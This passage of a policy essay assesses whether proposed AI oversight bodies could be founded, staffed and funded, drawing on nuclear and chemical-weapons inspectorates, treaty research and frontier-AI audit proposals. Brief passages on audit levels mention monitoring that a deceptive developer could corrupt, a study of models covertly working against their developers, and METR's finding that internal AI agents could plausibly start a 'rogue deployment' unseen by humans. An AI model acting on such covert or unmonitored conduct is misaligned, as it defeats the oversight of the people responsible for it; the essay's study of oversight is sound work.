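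A plan can also place the duty on an actor that already exists, as OpenAI's audit clause does by requiring developers to retain an auditor. But a developer cannot retain an auditor that does not exist, so by the first premise it has no duty to retain one until one exists.

A stronger reply assigns duties to those who could create the missing body. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers who witness an emergency can be responsible for failing to organize themselves, even though they are not yet a group. Stephanie Collins later developed the idea of "collectivization duties", which individuals may have when a task needs an organized group and none exists. These are duties to take steps toward forming the group, which acquires the duty to perform the task once it exists. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice*, held that everyone has a natural duty to further just arrangements not yet established,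 at least when doing so does not burden them too much. Gilabert describes "dynamic duties" to change present circumstances so that a goal becomes achievable later.

With this reply, a planner can replace "the auditor should check every developer" with tasks for existing agents. Congress should fund CAISI, CAISI should write the certification standard, and developers should keep records that an auditor could use. Each can start now, and readers can see who has failed to act. The revised plan is better than the original even for someone with no interest in the philosophy.

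The reply has limits. As Lawford-Smith points out, forming a group requires at least one other willing participant. A government that wants an inspectorate can propose one, offer terms and keep the offer open, but it cannot found an international body alone, so it could fulfil that duty and still have no inspectorate. Rawls's condition about cost also gives reluctant governments an excuse, since a state that fears a rival will say that accepting inspection costs too much. If a dozen governments could make the first proposal, a general duty to organize does not require any particular one to go first, so the plan has to name one.

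Having a duty also does not mean that an agent will fulfill it. Lawford-Smith argues that an agent's unwillingness does not cancel its duty, but that it would be foolish to rely on an agent that we cannot influence and have no reason to expect to act. If people have a duty to organize the missing body, the plan's demands bind someone, but that duty does not make the body more likely to exist.

### When a plan presupposes what it is meant to produce

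The circularity objection applies when founding a body requires the cooperation that the body is supposed to create. Suppose states want an inspectorate because they do not trust one another to limit dangerous AI development. The inspectorate would need access to their data centers. If each state will allow this only once it trusts the others, the inspectorate cannot start work until much of the need for it has gone.

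A similar circle can arise within a country if firms will not train AI auditors until the law guarantees them customers, and legislators will not require audits until there are auditors. This circle is easy to break, because even before the profession is established, a legislature can pay for the first training courses or require audits from a date several years ahead.

A plan is circular if its first step requires something that only the finished body could supply. Starting with a modest agreement avoids this problem if the agreement can rely on existing trust and then build enough for a larger one. Gilabert gives a historical example. Workers without the vote mobilized to win it, then used it to press for minimum pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces.

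A plan can also succeed at its first steps and then get stuck. Suppose trust between two governments could be measured from 0 to 10 and is now at 2. Sharing assessments of AI risks requires a trust of 2 and raises it to 4. Joint rules against one narrow misuse require 4 and raise it to 5. Admitting inspectors to data centers requires 8. The plan stops after two steps, even though it isn't circular, and it needs further steps that raise trust from 5 to 8. Promising that small agreements will "build confidence" is not enough unless the plan explains how they would do so.

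Gilabert warns that an intermediate arrangement may be more likely to persist than to give way to the next one. Developers could, for instance, argue that a voluntary audit scheme makes a binding one unnecessary. He also notes that the mechanisms that keep a mature arrangement stable, such as penalties for free riders, are not in place when people are trying to create it. An inspectorate may eventually help keep members in line by punishing cheating, but its founders need other inducements to get them to join.

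### Testing both objections on international AI oversight

International oversight is a hard case for both objections, because there is no world government that could order the missing body to be created. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reviewed attempts to develop shared approaches to AI through the UN, the OECD, the EU, ASEAN, the G20 and the G77, and found that none had delivered substantial progress on global governance. The UN generally cannot override its members on technology, and its consensus process risks limiting agreements to the little that every member will accept.

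Chatham House puts much of the blame on the two leading AI powers. It judges that the United States has no incentive to bind its industry through international agreements because it can regulate at home if it chooses. It also judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model.

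Most of this evidence concerns willingness. If Washington and Beijing both tried to found an inspectorate, they might well succeed, so one is unlikely mainly because they are reluctant to try. The UN or a group of smaller states would probably fail even if they tried, because that reluctance is outside their control. The reluctance is also a soft constraint. Chatham House describes the US administration as preferring to shield the industry from any regulation, yet President Trump has signed the White House accord on outside auditors. The accord is domestic and voluntary, but it suggests that a government's position can change.

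Koonin (2026), a former US Under Secretary for Science now at the Hoover Institution, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that the obstacles go deeper than present politics. He identifies three structural constraints on any attempt to control AI development worldwide.

The first constraint is verifying compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect nuclear programs because they need large facilities and rare materials. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that synthesize DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. One argument is that AI offers inspectors nothing comparable. Anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds, and a training run on rented computers looks the same from outside as other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting.

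Koonin's second constraint is self-interest. States abandon agreements that require too much sacrifice, and restraint on AI would mean giving up military advantages. Open societies would comply visibly, but closed ones could cheat, so a treaty might restrain the wrong side. His third constraint is the breadth of AI's benefits. Doctors, farmers and software developers would all lose from limits on development, and he doubts that any government could maintain such limits for long.

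Koonin also finds that a recent proposal to supervise AI laboratories as examiners supervise banks assumes, without examining it, that the laboratories would accept supervision. Banks accept it because they need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI laboratory could move abroad or release its models openly, and no national supervisor has authority over developers in other countries.

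The verification argument is weakest for the most capable systems. Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster, which he writes would take a determined actor only a credit card and a cloud account. Frontier models need far more. Chatham House cites an industry estimate of $527 billion for the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, and a projection by OpenAI's chief executive that a future training run could require $100 billion in capital. Chatham House names only a handful of companies that make the chips and supply the infrastructure. Spending on that scale is hard to hide, and a government could require developers to accept supervision in order to get chips and data centers, much as banks must accept it to keep their charters.

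But knowing where a data center is does not show what its owner is training there. Inspectors would have to go inside or see its records, and China objects to such outside access. For frontier systems, getting consent to inspections is therefore harder than finding the data centers. Inspections would still not cover older or smaller models, or weights that someone has already copied.

Koonin's argument about benefits also counts more against some bodies than others. An agency that halted AI development would make patients wait for better diagnostics, but one that tested models for a few catastrophic abilities would not have to, as long as it worked quickly. Koonin wants American laboratories to document their models' capabilities and safety tests for "a designated government body", but he does not say which body or who would pay for it, so his own realist program includes an assumed actor.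 Congress could create or designate that body without any foreign government's consent, which makes it far more feasible than a world inspectorate.

Both sources leave some room for building oversight in steps. Koonin rejects a comprehensive treaty but supports narrow agreements against uses such as AI-assisted design of biological or chemical weapons and AI-enabled attacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons. These uses cause severe harm, and banning them would barely restrict legitimate ones, so states would give up relatively little by complying. He models the agreements on the screening of DNA orders. He presents them as achievable goals in themselves, and his reasoning gives little hope that they would lead to an inspectorate. If the incentive to defect grows as AI becomes more decisive in war, each later step will require more trust than it would today.

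Chatham House describes a circular problem. International agreements cannot proceed without shared assessments of risk, but governments increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence and who may judge it. An international body would be the natural source of shared assessments, but founding a strong one would require the agreement that governments lack. A weaker body can start sooner. The UN has already set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without first requiring member states to accept limits on their own programs. But governments will still lack shared assessments if the major powers ignore the panel's findings.

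Governments can take some useful steps without other countries' agreement. Koonin recommends public funding for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave. He expects progress there to make later oversight easier. A single country can fund this work before any oversight body exists, though the research would not by itself persuade China or the United States to admit inspectors.

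Chatham House suggests that a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. Gilabert likewise thinks that people are sometimes more open to deeper reform in a crisis. A plan that relies on a crisis depends on an event that nobody controls and that could do great harm before the actor exists. The plan is more defensible if someone prepares in the meantime by drafting the founding agreement, testing inspection methods and training the first inspectors. Governments that decided to act after a crisis could then start with a partly prepared body.

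## How long new institutions take and how many keep working

Preparing before a crisis shortens the wait for a new institution, but a planner still needs to estimate how long the wait will be. One way is reference-class forecasting. The planner picks a set of comparable institutions, measures the time between the same two events in the history of each, and uses the median and spread of those times as a first estimate. The planner then adjusts the estimate for whatever is unusual about the new institution.

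Some bodies exist in law for years before they do the job a plan needs from them. The time a new institution takes should therefore be measured up to its first real piece of work, such as an inspection or a published test.

### Four founding histories

Three of the bodies below check compliance with international agreements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the nuclear test-ban organization (CTBTO). The fourth, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a national office that tests AI models.

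| Body | Proposal or start of talks | Legal founding | First real work | Time from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | December 1953 | 1957 | Late 1950s: technical aid to developing countries | About 5 years |
| IAEA safeguards | December 1953 (first public proposal in 1945) | 1957; first rules in 1961 | 1962: first inspection | 8 to 9 years |
| OPCW | 1980 | April 1997 | Mid-1997: first inspections | 17 years |
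| CTBTO | January 1994 (calls for a ban since 1954) | None; a preparatory commission since November 1996 | About 2000: first monitoring data to states; no on-site inspections | 6 years for monitoring; over 32 so far for inspections |
| UK AISI | April 2023 | November 2023, without a statute | May 2024: first published test results | 13 months |

American, British and Canadian leaders first publicly proposed nuclear safeguards in November 1945, according to a history published by the IAEA. Safeguards are checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. President Eisenhower proposed an agency in 1953, and its first General Conference approved a $4.1 million program in 1957, according to an IAEA chronology. But Fischer recalls in *Looking back* that, by then, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind was likely to happen soon. These were to reduce the superpowers' stocks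 of nuclear material, distribute the material for generating electricity, safeguard it, and act as a clearinghouse for secret know-how. The disarmament scheme had stalled, there was a glut of nuclear material, and a 1955 conference had already disclosed most of the secrets. Fischer, who worked for the agency from its preparatory stage, says it survived by taking on work that its Statute does not mention, including technical aid.

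Grumm, an insider, writes in *IAEA safeguards* that in 1959 the agency's safeguards division had five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors, no separate budget and no facilities to check. The IAEA's *60年原子能机构核查活动* (2022), a timeline in its Chinese-language bulletin, dates the first use of safeguards to that year, when the governing board approved them for three tonnes of uranium that Canada was supplying to Japan. Both accounts can be right, because the board could approve safeguards before anyone was available to carry them out. The first inspection, at a research reactor in Norway, came in 1962.

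Politics caused much of the delay. The board met six or seven times in 1958, for a week each time, and argued over issues such as who should represent China. Fischer places the turning point in 1963, when American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge. The agency launched two comprehensive safeguards systems between 1964 and 1971. Even so, it had only 40 inspectors in 1970, the year it became responsible under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for checking every non-nuclear-weapon state that joined. Grumm writes that the department had to train people for "a new profession, that of an international inspector". Anyone planning a corps of AI auditors should therefore estimate both when the first audit will happen and when, later, there will be enough auditors to cover every developer.

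The OPCW took longer to negotiate but far less time to start. A negotiating group began work in Geneva in 1980, governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, and the treaty took effect in April 1997. Inspectors were in the field within weeks because a preparatory commission had spent four years recruiting them and writing their procedures. The founding took 17 years from the start of negotiations, four and a half years from the signing, or about two months from the treaty taking effect. A planner who uses only the two-month figure leaves out the negotiation and preparation that made the quick start possible.

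The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) still exists only as a preparatory commission. The treaty opened for signature in 1996, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have all ratified it, and the United States and China are among those that have not. The commission has built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. But it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

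Britain moved much faster. The government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 with £100 million, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, and published the institute's first test results on AI models in May 2024. The institute had roughly 30 technical staff by then and has since grown to more than 100, with a budget of about £66 million a year. It is now called the AI Security Institute.

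### Why the fast cases were fast

Ministers could create AISI without anyone else's consent. They put it inside an existing department, which already had a payroll, lawyers and offices, and its funding came with the announcement. ChatGPT's release and repeated public warnings about AI had alarmed the government, and an international summit in November 2023 gave it a deadline. AISI also had a narrow task, since it tests models and reports its findings but does not license or fine anyone. By contrast, the early IAEA needed two hostile superpowers to agree, had four very large tasks, and had no separate budget for safeguards.

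A crisis seems to speed up the creation of an institution most when one legislature can act alone. Congress passed the law creating an overseer for company auditors within eight months of Enron's bankruptcy. Iraq's chemical attacks in the 1980s made the Geneva talks on banning chemical weapons more urgent, but governments signed the convention only after the Cold War.

Four histories are too few to separate these causes, especially since AISI had all of the advantages at once. But the need for consent looks like the most important cause, because the test-ban commission has had money and a narrow task for three decades, and a handful of governments still prevent it from inspecting anything.

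Because AISI was founded by ministerial decision alone, it has no statutory power to demand a model from a developer, and ministers can redirect it as easily as they created it. When they renamed it in February 2025, they also narrowed its work toward security and away from questions such as bias.

### From cases to an estimate

For an international AI inspectorate, the relevant interval is from the proposal to the first inspection. This took the IAEA between eight and nine years and the OPCW 17, while the CTBTO has not started inspections after more than 32. The median is 17 years and will remain so however long the CTBTO takes. Leaving out the CTBTO, the slowest case, because it has no end date would give an average of about 13 years, which is too optimistic.

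The estimate would be shorter if governments had already agreed on a text. The IAEA carried out its first inspection about six years after states approved its Statute in 1956, and the OPCW carried out its first about four and a half years after states signed its treaty. The CTBTO has still not carried out one after 30 years, so the median of the three is about six years.

A planner can use these figures to estimate the probability of one step in a plan before multiplying the probabilities of all the steps. For example, a plan might need inspections to begin within four years of the first proposal. None of the three cases managed this, but three cases are too few to justify a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives (0 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 0.2. A planner who wants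 to use a higher number should be able to explain why this inspectorate would be faster than the others.

A national testing office belongs in a different class, and the table's only case in that class is AISI, which took 13 months. One case can't show how much the times vary, so it would be prudent to allow one to three years. For CAISI, which already exists, the open question is how soon Congress would pay for its expansion.

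### Survival and performance

A new body can start on time and then fail. Governments founded 561 intergovernmental organizations between 1815 and 2005, counting only those with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist. Forty-seven (about 8 percent) ended within ten years of their founding, and roughly 20 percent ended within twenty. The loss is smaller than these figures suggest, because about 100 of the 218 merged with another body or handed their work to a successor, as the League of Nations did to the United Nations.

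Organizations with worldwide membership were much less likely to die than regional ones, and technical bodies did better than economic ones. The International Telecommunication Union, for example, has operated since 1865. Security organizations were the most likely to end without a successor. Part of the link between large membership and survival may exist because states join bodies that work and leave those that don't. Still, an AI inspectorate set up by a few rival powers for security reasons would be a fragile type of institution, while a body that wrote testing standards for any country to use would have better prospects.

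An organization can survive without achieving its purpose. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) classified 70 international economic organizations year by year from 1948 to 2013. All of them aimed at freer trade among their members, so she compared the members' actual trade with the amount predicted by a gravity model, which estimates trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. Gray counted an organization as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a zombie if it was active but trade fell short, and dead if it was inactive.

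About 52 percent of the organizations were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. Counting only the dead ones would therefore miss most of the failures. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organization, went eighteen years without a full meeting before reviving in 2012.

Trade is a rough measure of what an organization achieves. A secretariat might do a great deal for hostile countries and still count as a zombie because their hostility keeps trade below the predicted level. Gray presents the test as a minimum threshold, and her scores agree closely with three earlier attempts to rate such organizations. The 38 percent figure is not the chance that an AI inspectorate would become a zombie, because trade bodies do different work, but the method does transfer. A planner can decide in advance what output would show that the inspectorate is working, such as the number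 of data centers its staff enter each year, and ignore the number of conferences it holds. In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record, which would make a usable signpost.

### Whether treaties change behavior

An inspectorate can also do its work without changing what governments do. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined the existing quantitative research on whether treaties work. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations that measured a treaty's impact, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They converted the results to a common statistical scale to pool findings on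 outcomes as different as child labor and trade.

In the pooled evidence, only trade and finance treaties showed consistent evidence of achieving their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects, including more child labor. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit while facing few consequences for breaking them.

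Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature associated with better results. Mechanisms for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. This counts against plans that stop at inspection, because an inspectorate is an oversight mechanism. It also strengthens the case for treating "someone acts on a bad report" as an assumption the plan depends on.

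The finding has several limitations. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that a treaty may appear to have no effect because researchers have not studied it well enough. The common scale also records how clearly a result differs from zero, so a large study of a small effect can score higher than a small study of a large one. Governments may accept enforcement mainly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case adding penalties to another treaty would help less than the association suggests. Pooled statistics can also miss individual successes. By July 2023, for example, the OPCW had verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons stockpiles its members had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

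Checking declared stockpiles is easier for inspectors than finding what a country has not declared. The IAEA's timeline records the 1991 discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in Iraq, where the agency's inspectors had been visiting declared sites for years.

In the treaty research, studies that measured a treaty's effects from its signing found larger impacts than studies that measured them from ratification, and those that measured from entry into force found none. Hoffman reads this as evidence that treaties work through socialization, meaning that governments adjust to shared norms while they negotiate. If so, some benefit could arrive before an inspectorate opens. But governments that were already changing their behavior may have been more willing to sign.

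### Founding times and the pace of AI

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, tracks AI models' "50 percent time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025.

Several later estimates are near four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter METR measure that requires 80 percent success. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated 4 to 4.5 months in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). These estimates rely heavily on METR's measurements, so they are not separate confirmations.

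The IAEA took roughly four years to go from Eisenhower's speech to legal existence, and the OPCW took about as long to go from the signing of its treaty to its first inspection. AISI took close to one year. The table shows how much task length would grow during each wait if a given doubling time held throughout.

| Doubling time | During a one-year founding | During a four-year founding |
|---|---|---|
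| 89 days | 4.1 doublings (17 times longer) | 16.4 doublings (about 87,000 times) |
| 4 months | 3 doublings (8 times) | 12 doublings (about 4,100 times) |
| 7 months | 1.7 doublings (3.3 times) | 6.9 doublings (about 116 times) |

The right-hand column shows why these numbers should not be used mechanically. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Starting from 16 hours, twelve doublings in four years would lead to a task that takes one person about 33 working years. Doubling every seven months over the same period would lead to a task of a little under one working year, though both rates come from the same organization's data. The tasks are also mostly in software, where success is easy to score, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless for work that has to be right. A longer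 horizon also does not translate directly into more danger or more work for inspectors.

At all three rates, the first systems an inspectorate examines will be well beyond those its founders had in mind, so the founding treaty should not include detailed test methods. The IAEA faced a milder version of this problem. Its 1961 rules covered only reactors up to 100 thermal megawatts. It replaced them in 1965 and revised the replacement in 1966 and 1968. It could do this without a new treaty conference because its board approved the rules.

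### Whether AI belongs in any of these classes

A skeptic can object that AI resembles none of these cases. Nuclear inspectors count material that governments own, while AI inspectors would examine software that private companies change every few months. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, warns that analogies with organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed. States now tend to extend existing institutions, and the United States increasingly prefers nonbinding agreements to treaties.

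Those changes would make a new inspectorate slower, so the objection doesn't support an optimistic schedule. The review also cites the argument that the UN's climate science panel, a popular model for AI governance, followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. Anyone who counts only from the panel's founding will underestimate how long a similar body for AI would take.

A second version of the objection is that people remember the successes. Plans for AI often cite the IAEA. There is less reason for them to mention the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and still has no inspectorate because talks on creating one collapsed in 2001. Adding it to the three earlier cases gives two inspectorates that started and two that have not. The median is then above 17 years, and Laplace's rule lowers the chance of inspections within four years from 0.2 to about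 0.17. The bias is real, but the remedy is to look for the missing failures and count them.

A planner who rejects all past cases has only the plan's own schedule to estimate from, and people who estimate from a project's own steps usually expect it to finish too soon, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. A better response to the skeptic is to match cases by what causes delay, above all whose consent the founders need, and to ask which feature of AI changes that. One such feature may be that a few companies and two governments dominate frontier AI, so an agreement could start without 44 ratifications. The IAEA's history offers some support, since its broader safeguards rules followed within about two years once Washington and Moscow began to agree. That precedent shortens the estimate only for the period after a US–Chinese agreement, so the planner still has to estimate how long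 the agreement itself would take.

Trying several classes also shows whether the decision depends on which one is used. A plan that needs international inspections within two years fails in every class considered here. A national testing office with the same deadline would pass at AISI's speed but might fail at a slower one, so it helps to check whether its government has the money and legal authority ready. OpenAI's yearly private audits are harder to classify, because none of the four bodies is a private profession. The founding dates of existing audit and certification schemes would be a better guide for these audits than the history of any inspectorate.

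## Whether the actor would have the people, money and access

An institution can open on schedule and still be unable to do its job, as the IAEA was before it had inspectors. A planner therefore has to estimate the proposed actor's capacity, meaning its staff, skill, money, access to models and records, and legal power.

### Why one missing part can waste the rest

Whichever is scarcest of people, money and access limits how much a checker can do. Suppose a testing office has the staff for ten assessments a year and the money for twenty, but only three developers will let it examine their models, once a year each. It can carry out three assessments a year, and doubling its budget would not add a fourth. More of one resource can partly make up for a lack of another, since higher pay attracts staff and skilled testers can learn a good deal from a public product, but raising salaries would not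 give the office access to records that a developer refuses to hand over.

An organization can also have money but too few people. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that the organization was struggling to hire enough researchers despite substantial funding, which she described as a talent problem. METR had about 35 employees at the time and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

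Headcount is a poor measure of skill. Desai noted that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals can assess every aspect of an AI system alone. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to cover AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with specialists for subjects such as biological weapons. Few organizations have all this expertise, so they propose a lead auditor who hires subcontractors and takes responsibility for the whole result.

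A developer could reasonably refuse access to an evaluator that can't protect what the developer shares. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents in which outsiders tried to break into its systems. In one, in March 2026, attackers stole a key for running public models. METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

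A checker with the people, money and access it needs may still lack the power to use what it finds. METR had deep access when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The AI blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions, so outsiders could read the conclusions but not check all the evidence.

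### Four levels of audit

The capacity an auditor needs depends on how much confidence the audit is supposed to give. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors mostly trust what the company tells them, and at the highest they assume it may be trying to deceive them. In the table, "black-box" access means sending a model inputs and reading its outputs. "Gray-box" access adds some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access includes all of them.

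| Level | Duration | Access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use and of decisions; interviews across departments | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
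| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any process | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

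Brundage and colleagues are very uncertain about the costs. In January 2026 they judged that level 1 was achievable immediately and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

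The higher levels of auditing need more people partly because they cover the whole company. An audit of a flagship product can be accurate and still mislead, because the company may also run an internal model with wider permissions and weaker safeguards. The audited product can also change within days if the developer connects it to a new tool or relaxes a filter.

If a plan specifies only "an audit", its staffing needs are unclear. OpenAI's proposed yearly audit would need to be at least level 2, because a level 1 auditor largely accepts a company's own account of its controls and governance.

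### The gap between present practice and the proposed audits

Brundage and colleagues found weaknesses in seven aspects of outside assessment as it stood in December 2025. The table compares these weaknesses with the proposal's requirements.

| Aspect | Practice in December 2025 | Proposed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies publish little and sometimes do not name the evaluator | Standard reports that give scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasons |
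| Access | Most evaluators have only black-box access | Deep, secure access that increases with the level |
| Rigor | Methods and effort vary widely | A common process that another auditor could reproduce |
| Standardization | Companies negotiate separate, confidential contracts | Standard terms of engagement |
| Monitoring | Evaluators take one-off snapshots | Regular reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring |
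| Scope | Evaluators concentrate on models | Auditors examine the company's systems, hardware and governance |
| Scale and independence | A few developers volunteer, and evaluators rely on their goodwill | A large pool of accredited auditors under conflict-of-interest rules |

Nearly 50 people signed the paper. Several work for organizations that would carry out or sell such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in making the gap look both serious and possible to close. But the paper's account of current practice is specific enough to check, and parts of it are already out of date.

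Access has improved most. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports further access at Anthropic. These arrangements are still voluntary, and they provide little evidence about whether enough auditors exist to repeat the work at every company each year.

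### Who audits in other industries

A planner also has to decide whose capacity to build. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems, mostly American. The systems cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, securities, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. For each system, the paper examines who designs the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

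Public bodies do more of this work when the information is sensitive, claims are costly to verify, the risks are poorly understood, and failures could badly hurt third parties. In aviation, they take a large part in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body only checks the auditors. Public bodies also tend to be more involved where a few companies dominate the market.

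Frontier AI resembles aviation in most of these respects. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model tests, especially those that need gray-box or white-box access. Private firms could handle black-box tests and audits of governance and security, under public oversight. Stein and colleagues infer that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of public employees for auditing, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

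They call their staffing figures a first, simplistic estimate and note that the size of the AI industry may be a poor guide to the number of audits it needs. They also did not measure how well the nine systems work. This matters because heavy public involvement in aviation did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which Brundage and colleagues blame on excessive self-certification and deference to the company.

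Brundage and colleagues prefer mostly private auditors with public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep specialists, and that spreading the work avoids concentrating power over AI in one institution. The disagreement narrows at level 4, the top of their scale, where they expect audits to need government involvement for enforcement and access to national security information. At lower levels, the choice between public and private auditors depends heavily on which can recruit specialists. Both would hire from the same small pool of experts, and neither arrangement would enlarge it.

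### How large the field is

CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR employs fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR's website lists 25 technical and seven operations staff. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and announced a $40 million funding round. But it builds benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, which is different from auditing a developer. Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the largest specialist body, with more than twice METR's staff.

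Funding has grown much faster than staff. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, RAND announced that it and METR had received a commitment of about $38 million, nearly three times METR's contributions from all sources that year (RAND, 2024).

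Even so, METR's new $71 million would pay for about 70 level 2 audits at $1 million each. Finding people to do them would be harder, partly because the companies being assessed want to hire the same people. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by the research firm Glass.ai of 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai worked from public profiles, and the first three companies said the figure was too low.

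Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, describes economists and philosophers leaving universities for AI companies. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median professor's salary, but Hashim suggests that the chance to see the technology from inside may be even more tempting. If so, giving outside evaluators deep access to the technology would also help them recruit staff.

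Brundage and colleagues propose training academics, including graduate students, for part-time audit work. Many already have the technical skills, but they would need to learn how to weigh a company's evidence. Some will also want jobs at the companies they assess.

### An illustrative staffing estimate

A planner can turn these considerations into a rough number:

Full-time staff = developers × assessments per developer each year × person-months per assessment ÷ 12

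As an illustration, an actor that assessed six developers twice a year, at 40 person-months per assessment, would need 40 staff (6 × 2 × 40 ÷ 12). That is more than METR's entire named technical staff, who also do research.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so the input that could vary most matters most. That is the work per assessment, which could vary widely, whereas the number of frontier developers is fairly well known and a plan can fix the number of assessments. Four people working for six weeks on a level 1 audit would use about six person-months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months, to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. OpenAI chose four assessors with different subjects. If each did as much work as Apollo, one assessment would take 96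 person-months.

| Case | Developers | Assessments a year | Person-months each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 6 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Fewer developers | 5 | 2 | 40 | 33 |
| More developers | 8 | 2 | 40 | 53 |
| Yearly assessments | 6 | 1 | 40 | 20 |
| Quarterly assessments | 6 | 4 | 40 | 80 |
| Light assessments | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Deep assessments | 6 | 2 | 96 | 96 |
| High value for every input | 8 | 4 | 96 | 256 |

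Changing only the depth of assessment moves the staffing estimate from six to 96, a much wider range than either of the other inputs produces. Planners should therefore decide what an assessment includes before arguing about how many companies the law should cover. The estimate in the last row reaches the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues suggest, but only because every input is set high.

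The formula leaves out holidays, training and management. If staff spend three-quarters of their time on assessments, the base case needs 53 people. The formula also gives the average number of staff needed, but developers may release models at about the same time. If all six needed a 40-person-month assessment within the same four months, the office would need 60 people at once.

At METR's top advertised salary, the estimated 40 person-months would cost about $1.7 million in pay alone, well above $1 million. Twelve such assessments a year would cost about $20 million, so $71 million would last roughly three and a half years if METR did nothing else.

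### Giving a young institution too much to do

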